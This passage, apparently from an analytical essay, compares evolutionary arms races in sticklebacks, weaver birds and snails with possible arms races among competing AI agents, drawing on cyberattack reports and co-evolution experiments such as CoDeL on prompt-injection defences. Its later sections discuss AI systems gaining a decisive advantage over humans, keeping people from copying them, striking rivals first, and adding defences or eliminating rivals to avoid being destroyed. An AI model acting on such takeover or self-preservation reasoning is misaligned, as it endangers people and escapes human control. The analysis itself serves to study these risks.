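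*Freshwater Colonization, Adaptation, and Genomic Divergence in Threespine Stickleback* (Aguirre, Reid and colleagues, 2022) describes the same kind of change in two other Alaskan lakes, which biologists stocked with about 3,000 sea-run fish each. The change is fast because a small share of sea-run fish already carry the variant of the main armour gene that favours few plates. The variant enters the sea population because sea-run fish sometimes breed with freshwater fish. Selection in a lake can therefore begin at once, without a new mutation.

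Sticklebacks may lose their armour in lakes because there are fewer dangerous fish, but other changes that come with the move could also explain the loss. *The Genetic Architecture of Parallel Armor Plate Reduction in Threespine Sticklebacks* lists calcium, the steepness of streams, temperature, salinity and different predators among the proposed causes. The low-plate variant may also spread because fish that carry it grow faster in fresh water. Aguirre and colleagues add that the same stretch of DNA affects body shape and schooling, so selection on those traits could reduce armour as a side effect.

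The loss also usually stops before all the plates are gone. *Genomic signatures of the plateless phenotype in the threespine stickleback* reports that fish with no plates live in very few places, always alongside fish with some. One suggested reason is that the spines on a stickleback's back don't work without any plates, so a fish with none would be defenceless. If so, low armour in lakes may be a new stable state.

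### A defence that outlasted its enemy

In Africa, the diederik cuckoo lays eggs in village weavers' nests that match the weavers' own. Each female weaver's eggs look very much alike but differ from other females' eggs, which makes a foreign egg easier to spot. People took weavers to Hispaniola, in the Caribbean, more than two centuries ago, and to Mauritius in 1886. Neither island has a parasite that copies weaver eggs.

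For *Persistence of egg recognition in the absence of cuckoo brood parasitism*, Lahti (2006) swapped eggs between nests on both islands and in the parts of Africa the birds came from. Weavers in The Gambia rejected 55% of eggs that differed from their own in whether they had spots, but those on Hispaniola rejected only 15%. The island birds seemed to have lost much of their ability to recognise foreign eggs.

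The island birds could still recognise foreign eggs after about 60 generations without cuckoos on Mauritius and more than 100 on Hispaniola. Without cuckoos, the eggs in each clutch had become more varied and different females' eggs had become more alike, so a foreign egg on Hispaniola was harder to tell apart. When Lahti allowed for how much each foreign egg differed from the host's own, the island birds were as likely to reject it as African birds were.

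This also resolved a disagreement between two earlier studies. *The decline of an adaptation* (Cruz and Wiley, 1989) suggested that weavers on Hispaniola rejected fewer eggs because they no longer faced parasites. Ten years later, Robert and Sorci found frequent rejection there and inferred that the birds had quickly regained it. Lahti approximated each study's way of choosing test eggs and found that this choice explained the apparent recovery. The 1989 method again gave 15% rejection, and the 1999 method gave 64%, close to the original 68%.

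Lahti offers two reasons why the egg patterns decayed but recognition didn't. A weaver colours every egg it lays but rejects an egg only when it looks wrong, so an unused ability to reject may do the bird very little harm. Recognition may also depend on parts of the brain that the bird needs for other tasks. Lahti doubts that recognition lasted because weavers sometimes lay in one another's nests, since that would have preserved the egg patterns too.

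### What a decline shows about upkeep

A defence can burden an animal when the animal uses it, and maintaining it can be a separate burden even if no enemy comes. The burden of armour is nearly all maintenance, because a stickleback has to grow its plates whether or not anything bites it. Egg rejection may need hardly any maintenance. The fen warblers' behaviour and the weavers' unused ability are consistent with each other if rejection burdens birds mainly when they use it.

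If a defence persists after the threat has gone, this sets only an upper limit on how much the defence reduces the number of surviving offspring. Suppose 90% of weavers can recognise foreign eggs, and offspring always inherit their parents' type. If recognition reduced the number of surviving offspring by 5%, only about 5% of weavers would still have it after 100 generations without parasites. With a 1% reduction, 77% would still have it. An experiment on a few dozen nests could easily miss the smaller decline.

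Whether a host that has beaten its parasite stays safe depends partly on how much keeping the defence reduces the host's fitness. *Red-backed Shrikes (Lanius collurio) resist acoustic mimicry by the Common Cuckoo* describes cuckoos as having recently abandoned the shrike, probably because it became better at rejecting their eggs. If keeping that ability reduces fitness substantially, the host will slowly lose it and the cuckoos can return, which would make the contest a cycle. *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula* argues that most studies have found no loss of fitness from rejection, so resistance may last and keep parasites away.

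### When a new enemy arrives

Northern pike are invasive predators in several lakes around Cook Inlet, Alaska. In Warfle Lake they wiped out the sticklebacks, according to Aguirre and colleagues. That population never had the chance to evolve a response. Biologists then removed the pike with nets and in 2019 restocked the lake with 2,899 sea-run sticklebacks.

Such a collapse doesn't prove that the prey's defence had been lagging, because a defence can be settled against familiar enemies and still be useless against a new one. Light armour may have been the best level for as long as the lake had no pike.

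New England's periwinkles survived the arrival of the green crab and then evolved thicker shells on average. Some must have inherited thicker shells than others, and enough must have lived to breed while selection acted on that difference.

On Hispaniola, weavers faced a new parasite from the 1970s, the shiny cowbird, which lays white, spotted eggs unlike any local weaver's. In *Egg rejection behavior in a population exposed to parasitism*, Cruz, Prather and colleagues (2008) found that weavers rejected 85% of cowbird eggs in tests between 1999 and 2002, and more in areas where cowbirds were present. A defence that had evolved against an African cuckoo apparently worked against an American cowbird. But when Cruz and Wiley ran tests in the cowbird's first years on the island, they found little rejection of its eggs. Weavers may since have learned to respond to cowbirds, or rejection may have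 evolved further. Differences in method could also explain some of the change.

### Four tests

Biologists can use four kinds of evidence to tell whether trade-offs are keeping a defence from changing or a better response has yet to evolve.

| Test | If costs hold the defence in place | If a better response is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Measure costs and benefits | Animals with more defence leave fewer offspring | Animals with more defence leave more offspring |
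| Look for inherited variation | Stronger defenders exist but don't spread | Stronger defenders are absent, or are spreading |
| Remove the enemy | The defence weakens, if it has upkeep costs | No clear prediction |
| Increase the threat | The defence evolves to a higher level | The defence stays the same at first |

Measuring what animals would lose and gain by switching strategies is the most direct test, because an evolutionarily stable strategy is by definition one that no rare alternative can beat. The test is difficult when no animal uses the alternative. With birds that accept every egg, researchers could remove the parasite's egg themselves and count how many more young the parents raise. That would measure the benefit of rejection, but they would still have to estimate how many of their own eggs the parents would lose through mistakes and breakage.

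The search for variation matters because a lag can last indefinitely. If no dunnock has ever inherited a tendency to reject odd eggs, dunnocks will go on accepting them however many young they lose. Davies also suggests looking for lag in cuckoo hosts by comparing the genes of the cuckoo strains that specialise on different hosts. If lag explains acceptance, the youngest strains should have the least discriminating hosts and lay the eggs that match their hosts' eggs least well.

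Tests that remove the enemy or increase the threat can mislead if animals adjust their behaviour within a lifetime. Over nine years, magpies in Spain became more likely to reject eggs as parasitism rose from 40 to 60% of nests, but they may have been adjusting their behaviour, as the fen warblers did. To separate evolution from flexibility, researchers would have to raise birds from different populations in the same conditions, or track the genes involved.

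Biologists could apply the first test to the periwinkle by marking snails on a shore where crabs live and comparing how many offspring they leave. If snails with thicker shells than average still leave more, the shells have not yet reached their best thickness. If snails with average shells leave the most, the drawbacks of a thicker shell may have stopped the thickening, at least against the crabs now living there.

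## Whether the biological conditions for stopping hold among competing AI agents

Biologists can look for a settled defence in fossils, or in populations they have followed for decades. AI agents, programs that use AI to carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, have competed for only a few years. The evidence on whether their arms races would stop therefore comes from human history, simple models, short experiments and recent reports of cyberattacks. Much of it concerns people who use AI against other people, and so may be a poor guide to agents that compete on their own behalf.

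### Why attack and defence might stay in balance

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. In 2023 Maxwell Tabarrok argued that new technology has rarely shifted it much. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't overwhelmed the internet and defenders haven't stopped hacking. The share of people who die in war each year has varied enormously since 1400 but shows almost no long-run trend. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because attackers have to defend themselves too. A country that invents a better weapon can expect others to copy it, so it has good reason to develop a defence against it.

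A later forum essay adds that defenders spend more when more is at risk. Accurate long-range rifles made it easier to kill a president, but guards responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If a cheap weapon threatens a ship worth 10 billion dollars, the owner will pay for any effective protection that costs less than the loss it prevents. Forecasts in which attacks improve while defenders do nothing therefore exaggerate the damage.

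The worked model from the earlier sections behaves similarly. Prey with more at stake evolved more defence and escaped more often, but their total losses still rose, so defenders can keep getting worse off even when they hold the attack rate steady.

### Why a brief advantage might be enough

*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to Tabarrok, argues that war deaths are a poor measure of the offence-defence balance. When defence is strong, wars can drag on and kill more people, as the First World War did. Territory suggests a different trend, since four states now control about 30% of the world's land, surely far more than the four most powerful groups held 100,000 years ago.

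The reply's main objection is that an AI system would need the advantage only once. If one society conquers another, the losers gain nothing when the conqueror's weapons later become obsolete. An AI system might also not need to defend itself against its own weapons. If it didn't depend on human labour, it could use a weapon that harms only living things. Tabarrok's explanation for the balance would then fail, because the attacker would never have to become a defender.

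The reply also points out that the worst wars have become deadlier. Before 1600, no war on Tabarrok's graph killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several in each later century did. One reader answered that more of the world now fights at the same time. By that reader's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's people, but it hardly affected the global death rate.

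Like the shells of surviving lineages, the record comes only from survivors, since nobody would be here to compile it if one of the swings had killed everyone. The reply is right that a stable long-run average does not protect a group that might lose in the short run. It gives much less reason to think that AI systems will gain such an advantage, because its evidence is conquests of some human societies by others.

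### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

The balance can also depend on how much effort both sides make. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model this with software flaws. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect to use

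*A* × (100 − *D*) / 100

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

Better search tools help the attacker up to the halfway point and the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where an attacker can mass its forces at a weak point until the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front.

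They give four conditions that together produce this pattern. The first is that a full defence at any single point defeats the attack there. The second is that a defender that invests enough can provide a full defence everywhere, and the third is that one that invests less has to leave gaps the attacker can exploit. The fourth is that the attack as a whole succeeds to some extent if it succeeds at any point, and fails if it fails at every point.

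Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each interceptor stops its target 90% of the time and each side fires ten missiles, one gets through on average, and if each side fires 100, ten get through. Adding interceptors doesn't stop the rest, partly because they would start to get in one another's way.

The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. If developers add flaws as fast as defenders fix them, defenders never reach the bottom of the table. But if both sides use similar tools, they may find the same flaws. In the extreme case where both find the same 50, the attacker is left with no usable flaws instead of 25.

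This model gives the result of a given level of effort, but not how much effort each side will choose to make. It does suggest that one way for a race to stop is for the defender to fix everything, because further searching then gains the attacker nothing.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) is more pessimistic about cyberattacks that could bring down a whole financial system. In its model, both sides' AI capabilities grow over time, and the attackers' initial advantage in causing these rare disasters compounds. It favours building prevention into the system beforehand.

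### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes an arms race between programs written by a language model, an AI system that generates text and code. The programs, called warriors, played Core War, a programming game from 1984. Warriors take turns carrying out one instruction each in a shared, simulated memory, and nothing they do can affect a real computer. A warrior can overwrite any part of that memory, including its own code and its opponents' code, and the aim is to crash its opponents while it keeps running.

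A warrior's score depends on how long it survives and how many others survive with it. Suppose two warriors compete for 2 points, spread evenly over the battle. They split the points equally while both are running, and if one crashes, the other gets all the remaining points. If the crash comes halfway through, the warrior that crashed scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5.

The researchers first evolved warriors against one fixed opponent at a time, running 1,000 steps of search against each of 294 human-written warriors. In a typical step, the language model altered an existing program. If the new version scored higher than the best program that behaved similarly, it replaced that program. Comparing only similar programs preserved a variety of approaches, and the search worked much less well without this restriction.

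Together, the resulting specialists beat or matched 283 of the 294 human-written warriors. Individually, they beat or matched an average of only 27.9%, so most had probably adapted too closely to a single opponent. (Without any evolution, a warrior from the same language model beat 1.7% on average.)

The researchers then ran the contest for many rounds, starting from each of 96 human-written warriors. In each round they evolved a new warrior to do well against the original and every earlier winner. They tested the winners on 317 human-written warriors, and the share that a winner could beat or match rose over the rounds. One evolved warrior beat 80% of the 317.

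Warriors from runs with different starting points also performed increasingly alike against the same opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. Within each run, behaviour changed less and less from round to round.

The design of the experiment explains much of why this looks like a race approaching a resting point. Old warriors never changed, so the winner of round 2 could not evolve a reply to the winner of round 10, whereas crabs and snails can both keep evolving. Each new opponent also changed the test less than the one before, because the newest was one of two opponents in round 2 but one of ten by round 10. Evolution would tend to slow down under these conditions even if the contest had no natural resting point, and Kumar and colleagues say that they partly expected the slowdown for this reason.

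The convergence between runs is better evidence, because runs that had only slowed down would have stayed different. Some general style of play probably works well against many Core War opponents. But the convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. If the fitted trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. All the runs also used the same language model, and a different one might have produced a different result.

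Testing against old opponents also reduced cycles, in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. There were many cycles when each new warrior had to beat only the previous winner, and 77% fewer when the test included up to ten previous winners.

A snail faces only the crabs alive today, so the version with a short memory is closer to nature. But AI developers can store old attacks and test every new defence against them. That could make cycles rarer among AI agents than among animals, at least where defenders keep good records.

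*Digital Red Queen*, Sakana AI's summary of its work with MIT, suggests letting many agents evolve at the same time in future experiments. That would be a much better test of whether the arms race settles.

### Experiments in which both sides change

Other researchers have let both sides adapt, with mixed results. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), attacking and defending agents learned by playing a game against each other, and the defenders' survival time repeatedly rose and fell, probably because each new attack led to a new defence, which made a different attack worthwhile. This resembles fluctuating selection in hosts and parasites, but the sequence of tactics is inferred from the changes in survival time.

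In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) describe cycling and detachment as common problems for programs that evolve against each other. In detachment, one side gets so far ahead that small improvements no longer help the other, much as the most resistant garter snakes have outpaced the newts they eat. To counter both, they scored each candidate partly against a reference player that changed only occasionally.

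The stable strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time, and their method brought players very close to it. Without the reference player, the same evolutionary method left them slightly further from it than when they started. So the players settled because the researchers had designed the contest to produce that result.

*CoDeL* (2026) tested defences against hidden instructions meant to take control of an AI agent. It compared letting both attacks and defences adapt with keeping one of them fixed.

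| Side that adapted | Attacks that succeeded at first | Attacks that succeeded later |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29% | 3% by the tenth round |
| Defender only | 40% | 5% within three rounds, then 0% |
| Attacker only | 27% | 66% |

The defender clearly got ahead when both sides adapted. But it could learn from the attacker's latest successes in each round of training, while real defenders may learn of an attack only after it has done damage, if at all. The bottom row shows the risk of leaving a defence unchanged while attackers continue to improve.

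An apparent balance can also have little to do with attack and defence. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Ujwal Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two teams of language-model agents pay money into a shared pot, which grew and was then split equally among everyone. One team started with written rules to contribute generously, and the other with rules to contribute little. An evolutionary search then rewrote each team's rules in turn. Over 30 generations, the teams' scores rose from 0.37 and 0.18 to about 0.78 each, and they stayed nearly level for the last ten.

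The scoring formula explains why they stopped there. A team could earn up to 0.5 for making full use of the pot and 0.3 for survival, minus a penalty if its own members failed to contribute. Nobody could die in this game, so the highest possible score was 0.8, and both teams had almost reached it by cooperating. When the researchers instead rewarded the second team only for lowering the first team's score, the first team averaged about 0.2.

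In another game, agents gathered resources and could attack or steal. When both teams evolved, they again finished nearly level, but attackers with better information finished well ahead. Against a fixed set of cooperative rules, attackers trailed by an average of 0.27 points. They trailed by 0.66 after the researchers made lone attacks less likely to succeed and joint attacks more likely to succeed. The attackers had trouble getting several agents to the same target at once.

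### What happened to cyberattacks in late 2026

Cyber attackers and defenders already use AI. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that attackers can use it more freely. As Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, an attacker can easily tell whether an attack has worked, and usually loses little if it hasn't. A defender has to change systems that people are using, and a bad fix can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so people need to check what defensive AI does.

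At the start of November, defenders seemed to be keeping up. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, and that experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks. The NCSC expected defenders to keep a structural advantage because they control the systems under attack, but it warned that this was "not a given".

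Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Martin explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, only faster and more cheaply. Standard security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks the agency had seen. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute.

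This sequence fits the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which attackers gain first, but it also fits a lasting shift towards attack. A few months of reports aren't enough to tell the two apart. The attackers' goals still come mostly from people, and in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks much more than the goals behind them. But agents can reach real systems without a hostile person directing them, as models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did during security evaluations over the summer.

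### Steeply rising costs

In the cost model, races settle with both sides armed when each extra unit of arms costs more than the last. Some costs of protecting an AI agent probably rise this way. A defender can block the most suspicious messages with little effect on the agent's work, but each stricter filter blocks more of the messages the agent needs, and an agent that accepted no messages would be very safe but almost useless.

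Attackers' costs may rise much less steeply. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that another copy of a program often costs little to run and computing tends to get cheaper. Suppose that in the worked model defence keeps its original squared cost with *c* = 1, but each unit of attack costs a flat 0.5. The race still stops, but with attack at about 2.3 and defence at 0.5, and 85% of attacks succeed. So costs could stop an AI arms race at a point where the defender is very badly off.

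Every attacker has limited chips and electricity, so its costs must eventually rise more steeply. The point where that happens will keep moving as people build data centres and make programs more efficient. A settled race could then restart, as the periwinkle's might if thick shells took fewer resources to grow.

### Limits on attack

Just as a crab's claw can't grow without limit, hacking is limited by the flaws left to exploit. If defenders could find and fix nearly every flaw in their software, better hacking skills would bring attackers very little. Defenders can also change the rules of the contest, for example by requiring two separately controlled agents to approve a dangerous action. Attackers struggled to coordinate in the resource game, which suggests that such a rule could help.

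But these limits may not hold for long. Vermeij's warning that evolution has often overcome limits on attackers applies at least as strongly to AI, whose designers work to remove such limits. AI agents could learn to coordinate. And some attacks deceive people or other agents instead of exploiting software, so there may be no complete list of weaknesses to fix.

### Defences that work against many enemies

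Newts remain toxic partly because their poison stops nearly every predator except the garter snake. In the NCSC's view, basic security measures would likewise have prevented nearly all the recent attacks. The Core War programs also became better at handling opponents they had never faced.

Competing AI agents may lack the barrier that keeps one enemy's resistance from spreading to others. A heron can't acquire a garter snake's resistance to newt poison by watching the snake eat. If ordinary predators could copy that resistance, the poison would no longer protect the newt from any of them. AI agents can share a successful method or run the same program.

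### Easier targets elsewhere

Moon snails pass over a thick-shelled clam when they can get more food per hour from thin-shelled ones. Many cybercriminals are in a similar position. If they don't care whose money they take, an organisation can become a good deal safer by being harder to rob than most.

This protection depends on attackers having too little time to attack every target. A moon snail drilling one clam can't drill another at the same time, but an attacker who can run many copies of an agent cheaply can attack easy and hard targets at once. The only remaining limit is the cost of computing, and as it falls, more of the hard targets become worth attacking. Some attackers also want a particular target, such as a government or a rival AI developer, and won't settle for an easier one.

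Defenders also can't all protect themselves by being harder to attack than others. If weak defenders improve or go out of business, attackers may turn to those who relied on being slightly better defended.

### Slow innovation

A shell can remain an effective defence for millions of years because the mutations that would defeat it are rare and spread over many generations. AI agents can generate and test thousands of changes in a day, so a long pause in their arms race would be weaker evidence that it had settled than a pause in which the same number of attempts failed over geological time. Agents might try the easy improvements within a day, but the next advance could come as soon as someone trained a better model.

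Fast innovation helps defenders too. In Mougi and Iwasa's model, a stable outcome was more likely when defence evolved faster than attack. AI now finds many flaws before attackers can use them, but organisations often install the fixes late. The NCSC found that even government-linked attackers often used flaws that already had a fix. Those organisations are in danger because they respond late, and new defences won't help unless they use them.

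### What agents can do that species can't

Evolution has no foresight, so natural selection can favour more armour in every generation even when both species would be better off without any. AI agents can predict where a race is heading and change course, or prepare for a threat before it arrives. This foresight should shorten delays like those that leave cuckoo hosts defenceless. But it can also start a race early, if each agent arms itself against weapons that its rival may never build.

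Foresight is particularly dangerous when attacking first brings an advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat this advantage as separate from the offence-defence balance. Suppose two agents each have resources worth 100, and a fight leaves the winner with 120 and the loser with nothing. If whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time, striking first is worth an average of 84 and being attacked is worth 36. Peace is better for both, since each keeps its 100. But an agent that thinks it has more than a 25% chance of being attacked should strike first, because waiting is then worth less than 84 on average. Two agents could therefore go to war out of suspicion even if their defences were perfectly settled.

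A snail has no equivalent choice because it can't remove the crab population to protect itself. The reply to Tabarrok is most persuasive here, since an agent might use a temporary lead precisely because it expects to lose it.

If agents copy each other's advances, such leads should be shorter. Copying can keep two sides closely matched, which makes a lasting escape like the garter snakes' less likely. It can also prolong the race, because neither side falls far enough behind for improvements to stop mattering. According to the reply, an AI system might prevent people from copying it, for example by relying on discoveries they don't understand. Copying would then keep AI systems level with one another while people fell behind.

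Unlike animals, AI agents may also be able to negotiate an end to a race that leaves both sides worse off. But each would gain by secretly keeping some arms, so they would need a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement.

Software offers an unusual way to stop an arms race, because competitors can read each other's code. In the games that *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies, agents compete through programs, and a program that reads its opponent's code can choose to cooperate only if the opponent will cooperate in return. The study also simulated which of three types of agent would spread if the successful ones became more common. In one game, a single type tended to take over from almost any starting mixture. A population of agents can therefore settle, but whether it settles on honesty depends on what the game rewards. Outside a game, an agent would also have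 to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs.

### A stable population and a safe individual

Snails can stop evolving thicker shells while crabs still eat many of them in every generation, because selection favours the shell thickness that lets snails leave the most offspring, even if a thicker shell would make each snail safer. An AI agent whose main goal was to keep running would instead choose the safer defence.

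If each of 1,000 AI agents has a 1% chance of being destroyed every year, and developers replace the ten or so that are lost, the population can continue indefinitely. But any one agent has only about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years. An agent unwilling to accept that risk may keep adding defences long after natural selection would have stopped favouring more, or it may try to eliminate its rivals. Its rivals would then have more reason to arm themselves too.

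An agent that cares about finishing a task may lose little when it is destroyed if its copies can finish the task. Its attitude to risk could then be closer to what selection produces in a species than to that of a person trying to stay alive. Selection by developers might have a similar effect. If developers keep whichever agents do the most useful work, agents that devote too many resources to their own safety will become rare, whatever those agents prefer.

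People can't copy themselves, and nothing could replace humanity if it died out. If an arms race among AI agents settled with a 1% yearly risk of a disaster that would kill everyone, the agents' defences might stay the same for centuries, but humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving the first hundred years.
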